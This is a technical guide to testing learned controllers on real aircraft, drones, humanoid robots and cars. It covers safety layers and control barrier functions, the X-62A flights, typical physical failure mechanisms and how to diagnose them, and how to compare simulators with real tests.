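Testers use run-time assurance for dangers that develop faster than a person can respond. The Department of Defense calls it a deterministic "wrapper" around the software under test. A switching layer replaces the model's command with a backup manoeuvre when the machine is about to leave its safe states. The F-16's ground-collision system, for example, rolls the wings level and pulls the aircraft up when it predicts a crash. A filtering layer instead changes the command only as much as safety requires, so a test near the limit can continue.

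In *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection*, Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024) put a layer of this kind around neural networks that controlled small drones, which stood in for spacecraft. The networks had learned an inspection task by trial and error, and the layer enforced several limits on the drones' position and speed.

The layer should be independent of the model. At a minimum, the model must not be able to switch it off or change its limits, and the layer must be able to act without relying on the model. It should also have its own code, and preferably its own processor, so that a crash or an overload in one does not stop the other. A second neural network trained on the same data would not be independent enough.

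Separate software components can still depend on the same information. In Hobbs and colleagues' design, the network, the assurance layer and the safety trips all receive the same position reports, so one wrong report could cause errors in all three. The safety pilot depends less on these reports because he can look out of the window. But his command to take over passes through the same monitor that operates the safety trips, so a fault in that monitor might disable both the trips and his ability to take over. A tester can find such connections by tracing each protection back to its sensors and forward to the actuators.

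The Department of Defense says that an independent safety layer adds complexity, takes computing time and must itself be verified, and that defining the boundary between safe and unsafe states is a significant challenge. It also warns that safety is harder to ensure when a team adds monitors after the initial development.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function turns a safety limit into a rule about commands. The designer chooses a function h(x) of the machine's state x that is positive when the machine is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. The safe set contains every state in which h(x) ≥ 0. For an altitude floor, h can simply be the height above the floor. The rule is

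dh/dt ≥ −a h

where a is a positive constant. Far from the limit, h is large and the machine may approach quickly. The allowed speed of approach falls in proportion to h and reaches zero at the limit. Even if the machine always approaches as fast as the rule allows, h shrinks as h(0)e^(−at), which never reaches zero. A machine that starts in the safe set and obeys the rule therefore stays there.

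The filter looks for the command u that is closest to the model's command and obeys the rule:

minimise ‖u − u_model‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −a h

If the model's own command already obeys the rule, the filter passes it on unchanged. Here is the result for an altitude floor with a = 0.1 per second and a model that keeps asking to descend at 30 m/s:

| Height above floor | Fastest allowed descent | Command after the filter |
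|---|---|---|
| 500 m | 50 m/s | 30 m/s |
| 300 m | 30 m/s | 30 m/s |
| 100 m | 10 m/s | 10 m/s |
| 20 m | 2 m/s | 2 m/s |
| 0 m | 0 m/s | 0 m/s |

With a larger constant a, the filter acts later, which gives the model more freedom but requires a stronger correction from the machine. An aircraft that follows the rule exactly must decelerate at a times its current descent speed. With a = 0.1 and a descent of 50 m/s, that is 5 m/s², about half a g. With a = 0.5, the aircraft could keep descending at 50 m/s until it was 100 metres above the floor, but would then need to decelerate at 25 m/s².

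The example assumes that the filter can set the descent speed directly. In a real aircraft, the command affects vertical acceleration, which doesn't appear in dh/dt, so the rule puts no condition on the command. Molnar, Kannan and colleagues (2024), in *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions*, describe a remedy. The designer defines a second function, g = dh/dt + a h, and requires dg/dt ≥ −a g. For the altitude floor, this gives

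upward acceleration ≥ −2a (dh/dt) − a² h

In a steady descent at 50 m/s with a = 0.1, the right-hand side reaches zero at a height of 1,000 metres. Below that height, the filter gradually slows the descent. The simpler rule would do nothing until 500 metres, then immediately require a deceleration of 5 m/s².

A filter can prevent harm only if the machine can carry out its commands. Suppose the aircraft can slow its descent by at most 3 m/s² and is sinking at 70 m/s. The simple rule lets it continue until it is 700 metres above the floor, but it needs 817 metres to stop descending. Molnar and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematical guarantee no longer holds when limits on the commands are added in simple ways. They tuned their controllers to keep the commands reasonable, and tested them only in simulation. The designer therefore has to check that the machine can carry out the filter's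 commands from every state in which a test might begin.

### Learned agents in the X-62A

Agents trained in simulation first flew the X-62A in December 2022. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, a joint team carried out 12 flight tests between 1 and 16 December at Edwards Air Force Base in California. The laboratory's own agents fought a simulated opponent beyond visual range, and agents from the Air Combat Evolution programme flew close-range dogfights against simulated opponents. The aircraft therefore made real manoeuvres with no opposing aircraft to collide with.

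Engineers could change the algorithm on board within minutes. The laboratory's team could fly an agent, update it with the flight data and fly the new version within hours. An official described the safety-trip system as key to this speed. Because the trips did not depend on the agent behaving well, the team could change the agent without first proving the new version safe in every respect. This is a strong practical argument for an independent safety layer. However, the count of trials restarts with every update.

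*ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) is DARPA's own account of Air Combat Evolution, the military research agency's programme. Algorithms from four organisations flew from various starting conditions against various simulated opponents, with a safety pilot on board. The programme manager reported no major issues but "some differences compared to simulation-based results", without saying what they were. DARPA had also saved a year or more by skipping a planned phase of the build-up with smaller aircraft. A small uncrewed aircraft would have put no pilot at risk. Without that phase, safety depended more on the restricted envelope, the safety trips and the pilot.

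The following year, the agents flew the X-62A in dogfights against crewed F-16s, as Kohler (2024) describes in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. The team began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to offensive ones and ended with nose-to-nose encounters, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. The safety pilots could disengage the agent independently but never had to during the dogfights.

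This is encouraging evidence about those flights, but it isn't a reliability figure for one controller, because Kohler reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across the 21 flights. He also reports that the pilots did not intervene, but not how often the automatic trips did. A trip could end a run before the pilot saw any need to act.

*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by an Air Force test pilot, notes that the X-62A also did not use real-world sensors or face uncooperative opponents and contested environments. The flights therefore provide little evidence about perception errors. A follow-on programme, AIR, plans to add partial information and several agents at once, and another, VENOM, plans to use F-16s in their operational configuration.

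### A barrier-function layer in flight

In September 2024, Singletary and colleagues tested a layer called Guardrails on the X-62A. They published the results in March 2026 and believe the test was the first use of control barrier functions on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft. The layer completed all 14 test points in five flights. Human pilots gave the commands, sometimes trying to break the limits, so the results don't show how a learned agent would behave inside the layer.

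Guardrails doesn't search for the closest safe command. It repeatedly predicts what would happen if the aircraft began a backup manoeuvre now, in this case a level 180-degree turn, and finds the smallest safety margin along the predicted path. It then mixes the two commands:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

The backup command's weight λ is e^(−βm), where m is the margin (or zero if the margin is negative) and β is a constant. If β is 0.02 per metre, for example, the weight is 14% at a margin of 100 metres, 67% at 20 metres and 100% at zero. The method accounts for the aircraft's limited strength because the backup manoeuvre uses only commands the aircraft can carry out. It also needs less computation than earlier methods that start from a backup manoeuvre.

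In one test, the pilot tried to climb through a ceiling at 22,700 feet and then to dive through a floor at 18,700 feet. The aircraft stayed between them. In other tests, he flew towards a geofence, an artificial boundary in the airspace, and Guardrails turned the aircraft parallel to it. In the longest test described, he tried to breach a combination of the geofence, the floor and the acceleration limits several times in ten minutes.

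Every command that Guardrails sent was within the allowed acceleration range of 0.2 to 4 g, but the measured acceleration overshot the limits by fractions of a g. Singletary and colleagues attribute this to their simplified model of how the aircraft responds. They report a 100% success rate on the test points, but some would have failed a pass criterion of "never above 4 g". The simplest remedy is to set the commanded limit a little lower. Nested limits need space between them because a safety trip set at exactly 4 g could have ended the test each time the acceleration exceeded that value.

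The model behind the layer treated the aircraft as a single point and ignored wind. The aircraft also bobbed up and down near the floor while the pilot pushed against it, because the layer kept taking part of the control and giving it back. A layer with more authority would reduce the bobbing but leave the pilot with less control. A learned agent might make the bobbing worse, since it could respond to each correction much faster than a person, or in ways no person would. Finding out would require running the same tests with a learned agent.

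### How protection hides failures

A protective layer can make a poor model look good. Suppose a network completes 59 runs without harm, but the layer intervenes in 12 of them. Without the layer, the network might have completed as few as 47 without harm. If the layer fails once in every 1,000 times it has to act, the network and layer together will cause harm about once in 4,900 runs. If the layer has to intervene in half the runs of a later version, that version might also complete 59 out of 59, but it would cause harm about once in 2,000 runs.

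Training can make the problem worse because a model may learn to rely on the layer. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues trained 880 agents in simulation and tested them with and without protection (*Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, 2022). One task was to dock a spacecraft gently. The layer enforced a speed limit that fell as the spacecraft approached its target, much like the altitude rule. The table shows average success rates for one type of layer and one training algorithm.

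| Task | Penalty in training for triggering the layer | Layer on | Layer off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docking in two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |
| Balancing a pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Balancing a pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |

A tester who saw only the 92% would have chosen the agents that did worst without the layer. Penalising interventions made agents less likely to depend on the layer but did not rule it out. Dependence also varied with the random numbers used in training, so agents with the same design could differ in whether they depended on the layer. Retraining can therefore introduce a dependence that the previous version lacked. Hamilton and colleagues got the most consistent results from agents that trained without a layer and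 received a penalty for breaking the limits. This method is practical only where breaking the limits does no damage.

*Learning When to Act* (2026) describes an extreme case, a variant of a pendulum controller in which the layer intervened on 80.6% of steps. The combined system behaved like a conventional controller, so its success provided little evidence about the learned controller.

The first remedy is to treat every intervention as a finding. The log should contain the state of the machine, the command the model gave and the command the machine received. For a blending layer such as Guardrails, λ is never exactly zero, so the tester also has to decide what counts as an intervention, such as any period in which λ exceeds 0.1. The team can then restart a simulation from just before each intervention, with the layer off, to estimate what the model would have done. If the floor is an artificial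 one set high above the ground, the team can also switch the layer off in flight and let the aircraft sink through it.

A trial is a failure if a safety pilot or the test aircraft's trip has to intervene and the model will later fly without that protection. If the protection will go into service with the model, the acceptance criterion should include a maximum intervention rate. Repeated interventions at one test point are a good reason to return to the previous step of the build-up.

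The second remedy is to test the layer separately, before the model depends on it. Hobbs and colleagues propose flying it first with a scripted controller, checking collision avoidance, then the geofence, then both together, before bringing in the neural network. A script can command the steepest descent at a chosen height, or a turn towards the boundary at the worst moment, and repeat the manoeuvre exactly. A model that behaves well might never test the layer that hard. The pilots who tried to break Guardrails' limits served much the same purpose.

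Testers should check for unnecessary interventions as well as missed ones, since an abrupt pull-up in a safe situation can itself cause an accident. In Have Raider, an earlier Air Force flight test, the collision-avoidance system only recorded when it would have acted, while a safety pilot protected the aircraft. This is a simple way to find false alarms, but it cannot show whether the avoidance manoeuvre would have worked.

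## Which failures these tests reveal, and how to recognise them

A log of interventions shows when a run went wrong, but the remedy depends on the cause. For example, a car that left its lane because its commands came too late needs faster computing, but that may make no difference if the tyres slid. The table sorts the failures of learned controllers on real machines by cause.

| Mechanism | Sign in the recorded data | Test that provokes it |
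|---|---|---|
| Delay | Oscillation, or a long gap between measurement and command | Added delay, a hot computer |
| Actuator saturation | Command rises while measured force stays flat | Fastest and heaviest manoeuvre |
| Friction and contact | Slip, or contact earlier or later than planned | Wet patch, thin board on the floor, worn gripper pads |
| Sensor effects | Readings stuck at a limit, frozen or missing | Glare, vibration, interrupted signal |
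| Simulator errors learned in training | Same failure in most real runs, but not in simulation | Same manoeuvre in simulation with altered physics |
| Growth of small errors | Error rises with time since the last good measurement | Long runs, longer and longer sensor outages |
| No recovery from a disturbed state | Normal behaviour until a push, then commands that make things worse | Pushes, awkward starting positions |
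| Poor handover | Gap or jump in the commands when control changes | Takeovers at the worst moment |

One failure often sets off another, so the earliest sign in the log is usually the most useful. For example, a late command can lead to a violent correction that saturates an actuator.

### Delay and timing

Every controller acts on old information, because the camera, the network and the motor all take time. With a total delay of 150 milliseconds, a car moving at 20 m/s travels 3 metres before a command takes effect. A tester could add those 3 metres to the stopping distance, but in a closed loop the delay can also make the car swing from side to side.

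Take a controller that moves the car towards the lane centre at a sideways speed proportional to its offset y. Without delay, the car returns smoothly. With a delay of τ seconds, the speed depends on where the car was τ seconds ago:

dy/dt = −K y(t − τ)

With K = 4 per second, a car 10 centimetres off centre starts moving back at 40 cm/s, overshoots by about 1 centimetre and settles. With K = 12, it starts moving back at 120 cm/s and reaches the centre after 83 milliseconds. For the next 150 milliseconds, the commands are still based on positions from before it got there, so it goes 13 centimetres past the centre, and the next swing is larger.

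In this simple loop, the swings die out if Kτ is less than π/2 and grow if it is more. With a delay of 150 milliseconds, K must stay below 10.5 per second for the swings to die out. At that limit, a full swing takes four times the delay, or 0.6 seconds. A swing lasting a few times the measured delay therefore suggests that delay is the cause, though lag in the steering makes real swings slower. The effective K also rises with speed, because at a given angle to the lane, a car moves sideways twice as fast at 20 m/s as at 10 m/s. A controller with an effective K of 6 at 10 m/s has a K of 12 at 20 m/s, so with the same delay it can pass at the lower speed and oscillate at the higher one.

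According to *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026), a large network that turns images and instructions into robot movements needs 50 to 300 milliseconds for each computation, but the robot's joints need a new target at least every 20 milliseconds. The network therefore usually plans a "chunk" of half a second to two seconds of movement at once, and it does not respond to anything new while the robot carries out that chunk. A tester who moves an object just after a chunk begins will see the slowest response.

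In *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, Black, Galliker and Levine (2025) compared four ways of joining successive chunks of planned actions on two-armed robots, in 480 episodes that took 28 hours. They ran the robots at the normal delay of roughly 100 milliseconds, then added 100 or 200 more to imitate a larger network or a distant server. Two methods that averaged overlapping plans worked at the normal delay, but with either addition the arms oscillated strongly enough to trigger the robot's protective stop. Averaging can also cause collisions, because if one plan passes above an obstacle and the next passes below it, their average may hit it. A third method paused between chunks and got slower as the delay grew. The fourth kept each new plan consistent with movements already under way and lost no performance.

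Heat can cause a similar delay, because many processors slow down when they get hot. A network that takes 60 milliseconds on a cool morning might take 100 after an hour in a closed cabinet. The tester should log the computing time and processor temperature with every command, and repeat the hardest manoeuvre once the computer is fully warm.

Some oscillation has causes other than delay. In the simulated aircraft of *Deep Reinforcement Learning based Control Design for Aircraft Recovery from Loss-of-Control Scenario* (2026), the control surfaces chattered because training had not penalised rapid changes of command, so a faster computer would not have fixed the problem.

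### Actuator saturation

An actuator saturates when the controller commands more force than it can deliver. In electric motors, the limit depends on speed. For example, a hypothetical knee motor can deliver 100 newton-metres of torque at speeds up to 10 radians a second, above which the limit falls linearly to zero at 20. At 15 radians a second, it can deliver only 50 newton-metres. If a landing needs 80 at that speed, the knee bends further than planned and the controller commands even more torque.

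In *OmniXtreme*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had a humanoid robot perform flips, handsprings and breakdance moves. It completed 143 of 157 trials without a person or a safety system stopping it. Before the final stage of training, which added realistic motor limits, its flips were unstable and its acrobatic moves failed consistently. Adding the motor limits alone stabilised the flips.

Hard acrobatic landings also exceeded an electrical limit, triggering the robot's protection against excessive current and braking power. A motor that brakes a moving joint works as a generator, and the power it returns is torque multiplied by speed. The invented knee, braking with 50 newton-metres at 15 radians a second, would return 750 watts. The team got stable acrobatics only after it also penalised hard braking in training. A tester can look for both limits by running the most violent manoeuvre with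 a full battery, which can absorb little returned power, and again with a nearly empty one, which lowers the motor's top speed.

### Friction and contact

Forces change abruptly when a foot touches the ground or a gripper closes on an object. If a foot comes down at 2 m/s onto a board one centimetre thick, it lands 5 milliseconds early, and the leg takes weight while the network is still commanding it to swing. When Wang and colleagues added only the motor limits to training, breakdance moves, which involve many contacts, stayed unstable. The moves became stable once training also included random steps of up to one centimetre, surfaces with varying bounce and rougher starting conditions. The robot still failed more often at breakdance than at flips, completing 19 of 22 breakdance trials and 53 of 55 flips.

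*Challenges in Deploying Machine Learning* (Paleyes, Urma and Lawrence, 2022) points out that friction is hard to model and that small differences in a simulation can stop a controller from working on a real machine. The National Academies describe a similar weakness in a learned grasping system, whose success rate dropped drastically when the scene or the shape of the gripper changed. A tester should therefore try a worn gripper as well as a new one.

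### Sensor effects

*MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes a racing drone with a learned controller that reached 28 m/s and beat three human world champions in Abu Dhabi in April 2025. Its rotors could produce 7 g of thrust. In the sharpest turns, that thrust combined with vibration and noise to push the accelerometer to its 16 g limit. The position estimate then became badly wrong, and the controller, relying on that estimate, steered the drone into a gate. With one version of the controller, the drone crashed twice in four flights. The team then changed the software to replace suspect readings with predictions from a model of the drone's motion, and the next three flights succeeded.

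On the same drone, the camera cable bent under high thrust and touched other electronics. The interference corrupted between 8% and 75% of the images in ten recorded flights, two of which ended in crashes. Most of the corruption occurred during hard acceleration, so a bench test with the drone at rest would probably have missed it.

The pattern of missing images matters as much as the percentage. If a camera takes 90 images a second and loses half of them independently, it will almost never go half a second without an image. If it loses them in bursts, half-second gaps may be common. Van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko (2026), in *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning*, therefore simulated clustered outages when they trained a network to fly a small aircraft by camera. They also simulated delayed detections. If a detection is 100 milliseconds old and the aircraft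 is turning at 60 degrees a second, combining it with the current heading puts the detected object 6 degrees out of place. An error that grows with turning speed suggests that the detection and heading come from different times.

Glare is easier to create on purpose. City News Service's *Battle Lines Drawn as China Carmakers Challenge Tesla in Self-Driving* lists tunnel exits, heavy rain and thick fog among the conditions that can blind a car's cameras, and reports that most Chinese makers keep laser sensors for these conditions. On a track, the tester can drive out of a dark shed into low sun and check how long the network takes to detect objects again.

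### Simulator errors learned in training

Training by trial and error rewards whatever works in the simulator, including movements that work only because the simulated physics is wrong. If simulated shoes never slip, a robot may learn to lean so far that real shoes would slip. The typical sign is a manoeuvre that succeeds easily in simulation and fails in much the same way in most real runs.

The humanoid's acrobatics fit this pattern. In simulation, the network succeeded on 95.2% of the hardest motions before the final stage of training and 95.6% afterwards. That small difference did not predict the results on the real robot, where the earlier version consistently failed at acrobatics and the later version performed them stably. The earlier simulator had allowed torques that the real motors could not produce.

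A team can't always find the error. *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026) describes adjusting a simulator to match recordings from a real robot, then retraining the controller in it. This didn't work for a Digit humanoid that fell whenever it walked backwards. The recordings contained no successful backward steps, no adjustment made the simulated robot fall as the real one did, and the retrained controllers failed in the same way as the original. In such a case, it may be better to start by holding the real robot in a harness and collecting a few supported backward steps.

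A tester can look for this weakness before the machine moves. If a 10% cut in simulated friction or motor torque turns most successes into failures, the manoeuvre depends on a value that may be wrong in the simulator.

### Growth of small errors

The racing drone's bad cable also shows how errors build up. In one flight, the drone covered more than 25 metres without a valid image. It passed through one gate and hit the next. Without images, its software had to estimate its position from measured accelerations, and an acceleration error b produces a position error of bt²/2 after t seconds. With a hypothetical error of 1 m/s², the drone would be off by 13 centimetres after half a second, 50 centimetres after one second and 1.1 metres after 1.5 seconds. The gates had 1.5-metre openings, so a drone aimed at the middle had less than 75 centimetres to spare on either side.

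The tester can provoke this failure by cutting the camera signal for longer and longer periods. If doubling the outage quadruples the position error, the acceleration measurement is the likely cause. If the error only doubles, the speed estimate was probably wrong when the outage began.

### Failure to recover from a disturbed state

A controller may walk or drive well but have little experience of being knocked off course. *Physical AI* (2026) notes that in humanoids, a local error can spread through the whole body until the robot loses its balance.

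We can estimate how quickly a robot must respond to a push with a simple model of balance, in which the robot is a weight at height h on a light leg. After a push that gives it speed v, the robot has to place its foot v/√(g/h) further in the direction of the push to come to rest. For a height of 0.7 metres and a speed of 0.5 m/s, this is 13 centimetres. The distance grows exponentially while the robot waits. After 150 milliseconds it is 23 centimetres, and after 300 milliseconds it is 41 centimetres, which may be further than the leg can reach.

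The tester should push the robot in several directions, at several points in the stride, and harder than in training. Wang and colleagues trained their humanoid with random pushes of up to 0.5 m/s along each horizontal axis, so a test at 0.3 m/s would stay within the range it was trained on. Awkward starting positions also matter for wheeled machines, as in the J-turn trials that began before the car had settled.

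### Poor handover

Handover can fail because the controller disengages unexpectedly, signals for help too late or passes on a state from which nobody could recover. BMWBlog's *The BMW iX3 Beat Tesla And Volvo* (2026) reports a test of seven cars by the British magazine *Auto Express* in which a Tesla Model Y's driver assistance switched off 11 times in response to the driver's inputs. The winning BMW blended such inputs with its own steering. BMWBlog is a site for BMW enthusiasts, but the scores come from the magazine.

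An unexpected switch-off matters most in a bend. If the steering straightens as a car enters a bend of 400 metres radius at 20 m/s, and the driver does nothing, the car is 1.1 metres off its path after 1.5 seconds. The tester should nudge the wheel in bends as well as on straight roads, and record when the assistance stopped, when the driver could have noticed and when the driver's own steering took effect.

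A timely warning doesn't guarantee a good handover. OECD's *China Delays Mass Production of Self-Driving Cars After Fatal AI Crash* (2025) records a fatal road accident in which a car in assisted mode gave warnings but the driver lost control. The acceptance criterion should require that the car is back under control, not just that the warning sounded.

Backup controllers need similar tests. In *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a researcher pushed a walking robot over, and the team switched to a protective falling controller at the same moment. The robot braced itself, but the trial did not show whether software could have detected the fall in time. *SafeFall* (2025) adds a network that predicts falls. Its protective controller cut peak contact forces by 68.3% compared with unprotected falls, and its false-alarm rate was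 0.06%. A tester would want to know whether that rate is per prediction or per walk. At 50 predictions a second, a per-prediction rate would mean that a healthy robot threw itself to the ground about every 33 seconds, whereas a per-walk rate would mean it did so very rarely.

### Diagnosing a failure

Testers cannot identify the mechanism behind a failure from a pass or fail result alone. In July 2025, the Chinese car site Dongchedi (also called Dcar) and the state broadcaster CCTV published tests of driver-assistance systems. *Real-World ADAS Tests On Chinese Highways And Urban Roads* (Keran, 2025) reports that the tests covered 36 vehicles and 15 scenarios and used a temporarily closed highway. According to Hindustan Times' *Tesla wins China’s ADAS test, outshines BYD Denza, Xiaomi SU7*, which relays a Reuters report, two Tesla models passed five of the six highway scenarios and Xiaomi's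 SU7 passed one. Huawei's car alliance dismissed the exercise as a "so-called test".

The published results aren't enough to settle that dispute, and even the number of runs is uncertain. ChinaEVHome's *Dongchedi’s ADAS Test Sparks Heated Debate* (2025) counts 183 highway tests, while the headline of Electrek's *Chinese real-world self-driving test* (2025) mentions 216 crashes. Since 216 is 36 cars multiplied by six scenarios, it is probably the number of planned runs. A car that hit a dummy might have detected it late, detected it but braked weakly, or handed control to the driver. Each failure would require a different repair, and only the car's own recordings could show which one happened.

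With recordings available, the tester should first repeat the run under the same conditions. A failure that recurs every time is easier to investigate, but one that does not recur may still be real. Falls in particular are chaotic, so tiny differences at the start can determine whether and how a robot falls. When a failure does not recur, the tester compares failure rates over many runs.

She can then change one factor at a time. Delay is hard to isolate because it varies by itself. In *Learning Native Continuation for Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2026), the network took about 170 milliseconds, and the researchers added idle time after each computation to keep the total at 266.7 milliseconds, so that differences in delay would not distort their comparison of methods. Wang and colleagues instead added one improvement after another to their training. This showed that acrobatics became stable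 with all three, but not whether the penalty on hard braking alone would have been enough.

To help locate the fault, the tester feeds the recorded inputs to the same network on another computer, with the same random numbers if the network uses any. If the outputs match the recorded commands, the original computer ran the network correctly, and she should check whether the inputs were correct and whether the machine carried out the commands. If the outputs differ, she should suspect the timing, the software version or the original computer.

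Bahnam and colleagues replayed recordings from the failed flights through their corrected position software. It traced the drone's real path into the gate, whereas the original software had put the drone somewhere else, so the fault was in the position estimate. The replay was better evidence than the flight results. The drone crashed in two of four flights before the correction and none of three afterwards, but even if the correction had made no difference, there would have been a 29% chance that both crashes fell among the first four flights.

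A fault may also lie in the test rig. The drone's camera sat on a flexible mount whose angle often changed after an impact or repair. An error of 2 degrees shifts the apparent position of a gate 10 metres away by 35 centimetres. After each crash, the team flew a lap with one of its safer networks and recalculated the camera angle from the images. Without that step, a tester might have blamed the next network for errors caused by a camera knocked out of position in an earlier crash.

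Running a simple scripted controller on the same rig is often the quickest way to tell a fault in the trained model from a limit of the hardware. *Humanoid Factors* (2026) describes a robot that circled a 2-centimetre target instead of stopping at it, most severely at full stretch. It circled in simulation too, which suggests that the network had not learned to stop. But gravity loads the shoulder most at full stretch, and the researchers could not separate the two effects. If a scripted controller could hold the arm still at that distance, the arm's weight would be a much less likely explanation.

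Testers should not automatically exclude failures caused by the rig. The drone team's most reliable network completed 38 of 43 flights, and the team attributed most of the other five to development or hardware problems. A tester can exclude such a run if the faulty part exists only on the rig and she wrote the exclusion rule beforehand. If the same part will go into service, the run counts as a system failure.

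### What these tests miss

Wear takes longer to appear than most test campaigns last. The 28 hours of robot-arm trials are a long campaign by research standards, but they are only 0.7% of the 4,000 hours a robot on two shifts might work in a year. Over a year, gears loosen, gripper pads harden and camera lenses get scratched. Fitting worn parts for the test helps, but the tester has to guess which parts will wear and in what combination.

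Surroundings also change slowly, a deployment problem that Paleyes and colleagues listed in 2022 as concept drift. New types of vehicle appear on the road, or a factory changes the packaging its robot handles. The National Academies warn that systems in open surroundings will meet new things even within their operating envelope, and that software for detecting them is never perfect. A network trained to separate cars from lorries learns only the features that distinguish those two, so it may confidently classify a new kind of vehicle as one or the other. Testers can include objects that are new to the network, but only ones they can think of.

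Failures caused by rare coincidences are hard to find because each condition may seem harmless when tested alone. Internet Info Agency's *Changan Qiyuan A07 Fatal Highway Crash* (2026) describes an October 2025 crash in which a car with driver assistance hit the back of a lorry, killing three people. According to the report, the causes were a distracted driver and a lorry illegally occupying the lane. If drivers were dangerously distracted 1% of the time and a lorry blocked the lane once in 10,000 hours, the two would coincide once in a million hours, provided they were independent. They may not be, since drivers who trust the assistance on a quiet motorway are probably more likely to look away.

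People also adapt to a system over weeks. Some drivers will come to rely on the assistance too much, and others will turn it off. A professional driver on a track knows they are being tested and stays alert. In the *Auto Express* comparison, the testers found the Leapmotor B10's aids so poor that they switched them off, although the car has a five-star Euro NCAP safety rating, according to BMWBlog. A track test of emergency braking with the aids switched on cannot predict how many owners will switch them off. A team can learn more by lending cars to ordinary drivers for several weeks and recording when they use the system, where they look and how quickly they take over.

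## What these tests add to simulation

A simulator would have missed the racing drone's faulty camera cable unless someone had modeled the fault. A pass in simulation means the model will pass on the real machine only if that machine resembles the simulated one in every respect that affects the outcome, including those nobody thought of. A physical test checks this resemblance, but only in the few conditions the team has time to try.

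### Why more simulated trials are not enough

A success rate from simulation can be wrong because the tester ran too few trials (sampling error) or because the simulator differs from reality (model error). More trials reduce only the sampling error. If a controller's long-run success rate is 95% in simulation but only 80% in reality, running more simulated trials will bring the estimate closer to 95% and leave the 15-point model error unchanged.

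| Evidence | Typical sampling error | Model error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 simulated trials | 2.2 points | 15 points |
| 10,000 simulated trials | 0.2 points | 15 points |
| 1,000,000 simulated trials | 0.02 points | 15 points |
| 8 real runs | 14 points | None |
| 40 real runs | 6.3 points | None |

After a million simulated trials, the tester knows the simulated success rate almost exactly, but it differs from the real rate by 15 points. She cannot discover this gap from the simulated results. Eight real runs are a slightly better guide to the real rate.

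She can also combine the two kinds of evidence. Suppose she picks 40 of the simulated conditions at random and repeats them on a track. In six of them the simulated car passes but the real one fails, and the opposite never happens. She subtracts 6/40, or 15 points, from the simulated 95% and gets 80%, with a typical error of 5.6 points. The simulator has added little, since 40 real runs alone would have given a typical error of 6.3 points. If only two of the 40 pairs disagree in this way, the corrected rate is 90% with a typical error of 3.4 points, which would take about 76 real runs without the simulator. A simulator saves real runs only if its results usually match the real ones in individual conditions. The correction is unreliable if she repeats only the conditions she considers safe, because the simulator may be less accurate in the others.

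### Comparing a simulator with the real machine

The tester first has to match the conditions of the real and simulated runs, including speed, load, surface and starting state. If the real car was slower than the simulated one, she can't tell whether a difference in the results comes from the speed or the simulator. The software should match too, and the Department of Defense recommends running the machine's actual software in the simulation where practical.

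She then compares the recorded quantities over time, as well as the final result, because two errors in a simulator can cancel each other out. Suppose a real car has a friction coefficient of 0.7 and brakes that respond in 0.1 seconds, while the simulated car has values of 0.9 and 0.42 seconds. Both cars stop from 20 m/s in 31 metres, but from 40 m/s the real car needs 121 metres and the simulated one 108. Recording the deceleration during the stop from 20 m/s would have revealed the problem, since the real car slows at 6.9 m/s² and the simulated one at 8.8.

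Finally, she can run several models in both the simulator and the real tests and compare their scores. This is the most direct check if she wants to use the simulator to choose between models, but it requires many real runs.

### The J-turn on a real car

After their 1,152 simulated trials, Chandra Shekar and colleagues recorded two J-turns by a Mini Cooper S with a steering robot in an open car park. A failed J-turn can end in a rollover, so they used the simulation to choose a safe reverse speed of about 6 m/s. The simulation predicted that the car could complete the turn at that speed without approaching a physical limit.

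| Quantity | First real run | Second real run | Average of accepted simulated trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heading change | 179.3° | 170.7° | 181.6° |
| Peak sideways acceleration | 1.55 m/s² | 4.88 m/s² | 17.03 m/s² |
| Peak yaw rate | 40.0°/s | 127.8°/s | 150.0°/s |
| Peak roll angle | 2.63° | 1.94° | 0.25° |

Both runs met the completion criterion, the second by less than one degree, and the car remained stable. The simulated heading change was therefore about right. But the simulated sideways acceleration was 3.5 to 11 times the measured value, and the simulated roll was about a tenth of the measured roll.

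The simulated car accelerated harder than the real car but leaned less, a combination that its higher speed cannot explain. The simulated cars reached a peak speed of 12.8 m/s in the comparison runs, against 5.6 m/s for the real car, so they could be expected to accelerate harder. They should also have leaned more, because the force on a car's body grows with its sideways acceleration. In the second real run, the car rolled 0.40 degrees for each m/s² of sideways acceleration, 28 times the simulated figure of 0.014 degrees.

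Chandra Shekar and colleagues suspect that the simulated suspension is too stiff, because the simulated accelerometer recorded sharp sideways spikes while the body barely rolled. The simulator's acceleration readings were already unusable for judging tyre grip, and this defect makes its roll readings unusable too, however many trials are run.

The real measurements have a similar but smaller problem. The car leaned more in the first run than in the second, even though the measured sideways acceleration was less than a third as high. A sloping car park or a loosely mounted sensor might account for this. The difference is too small to explain the simulator's errors, but it means the real data need checking too.

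The researchers also report that peak sideslip agreed closely, at 87.6 degrees on the real car and about 85 in simulation, but this comparison mostly repeats the heading measurement. The car had no sideslip sensor, so they calculated the angle from the change in heading, assuming that the direction of travel stayed nearly constant. Under that assumption, any car that turns through 180 degrees passes through a sideslip of 90 degrees. Aerial video supports the assumption by showing the car continuing in its original direction as it turned.

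They measured a yaw rate of 40 degrees a second, compared with 208 in the simulated comparison runs, and attributed most of the gap to speed. Scaling the measurement in proportion to speed raises it to only 91. The same scaling gives 292 for the second run, so the scaled results fall on either side of the simulated value and neither confirm nor refute it.

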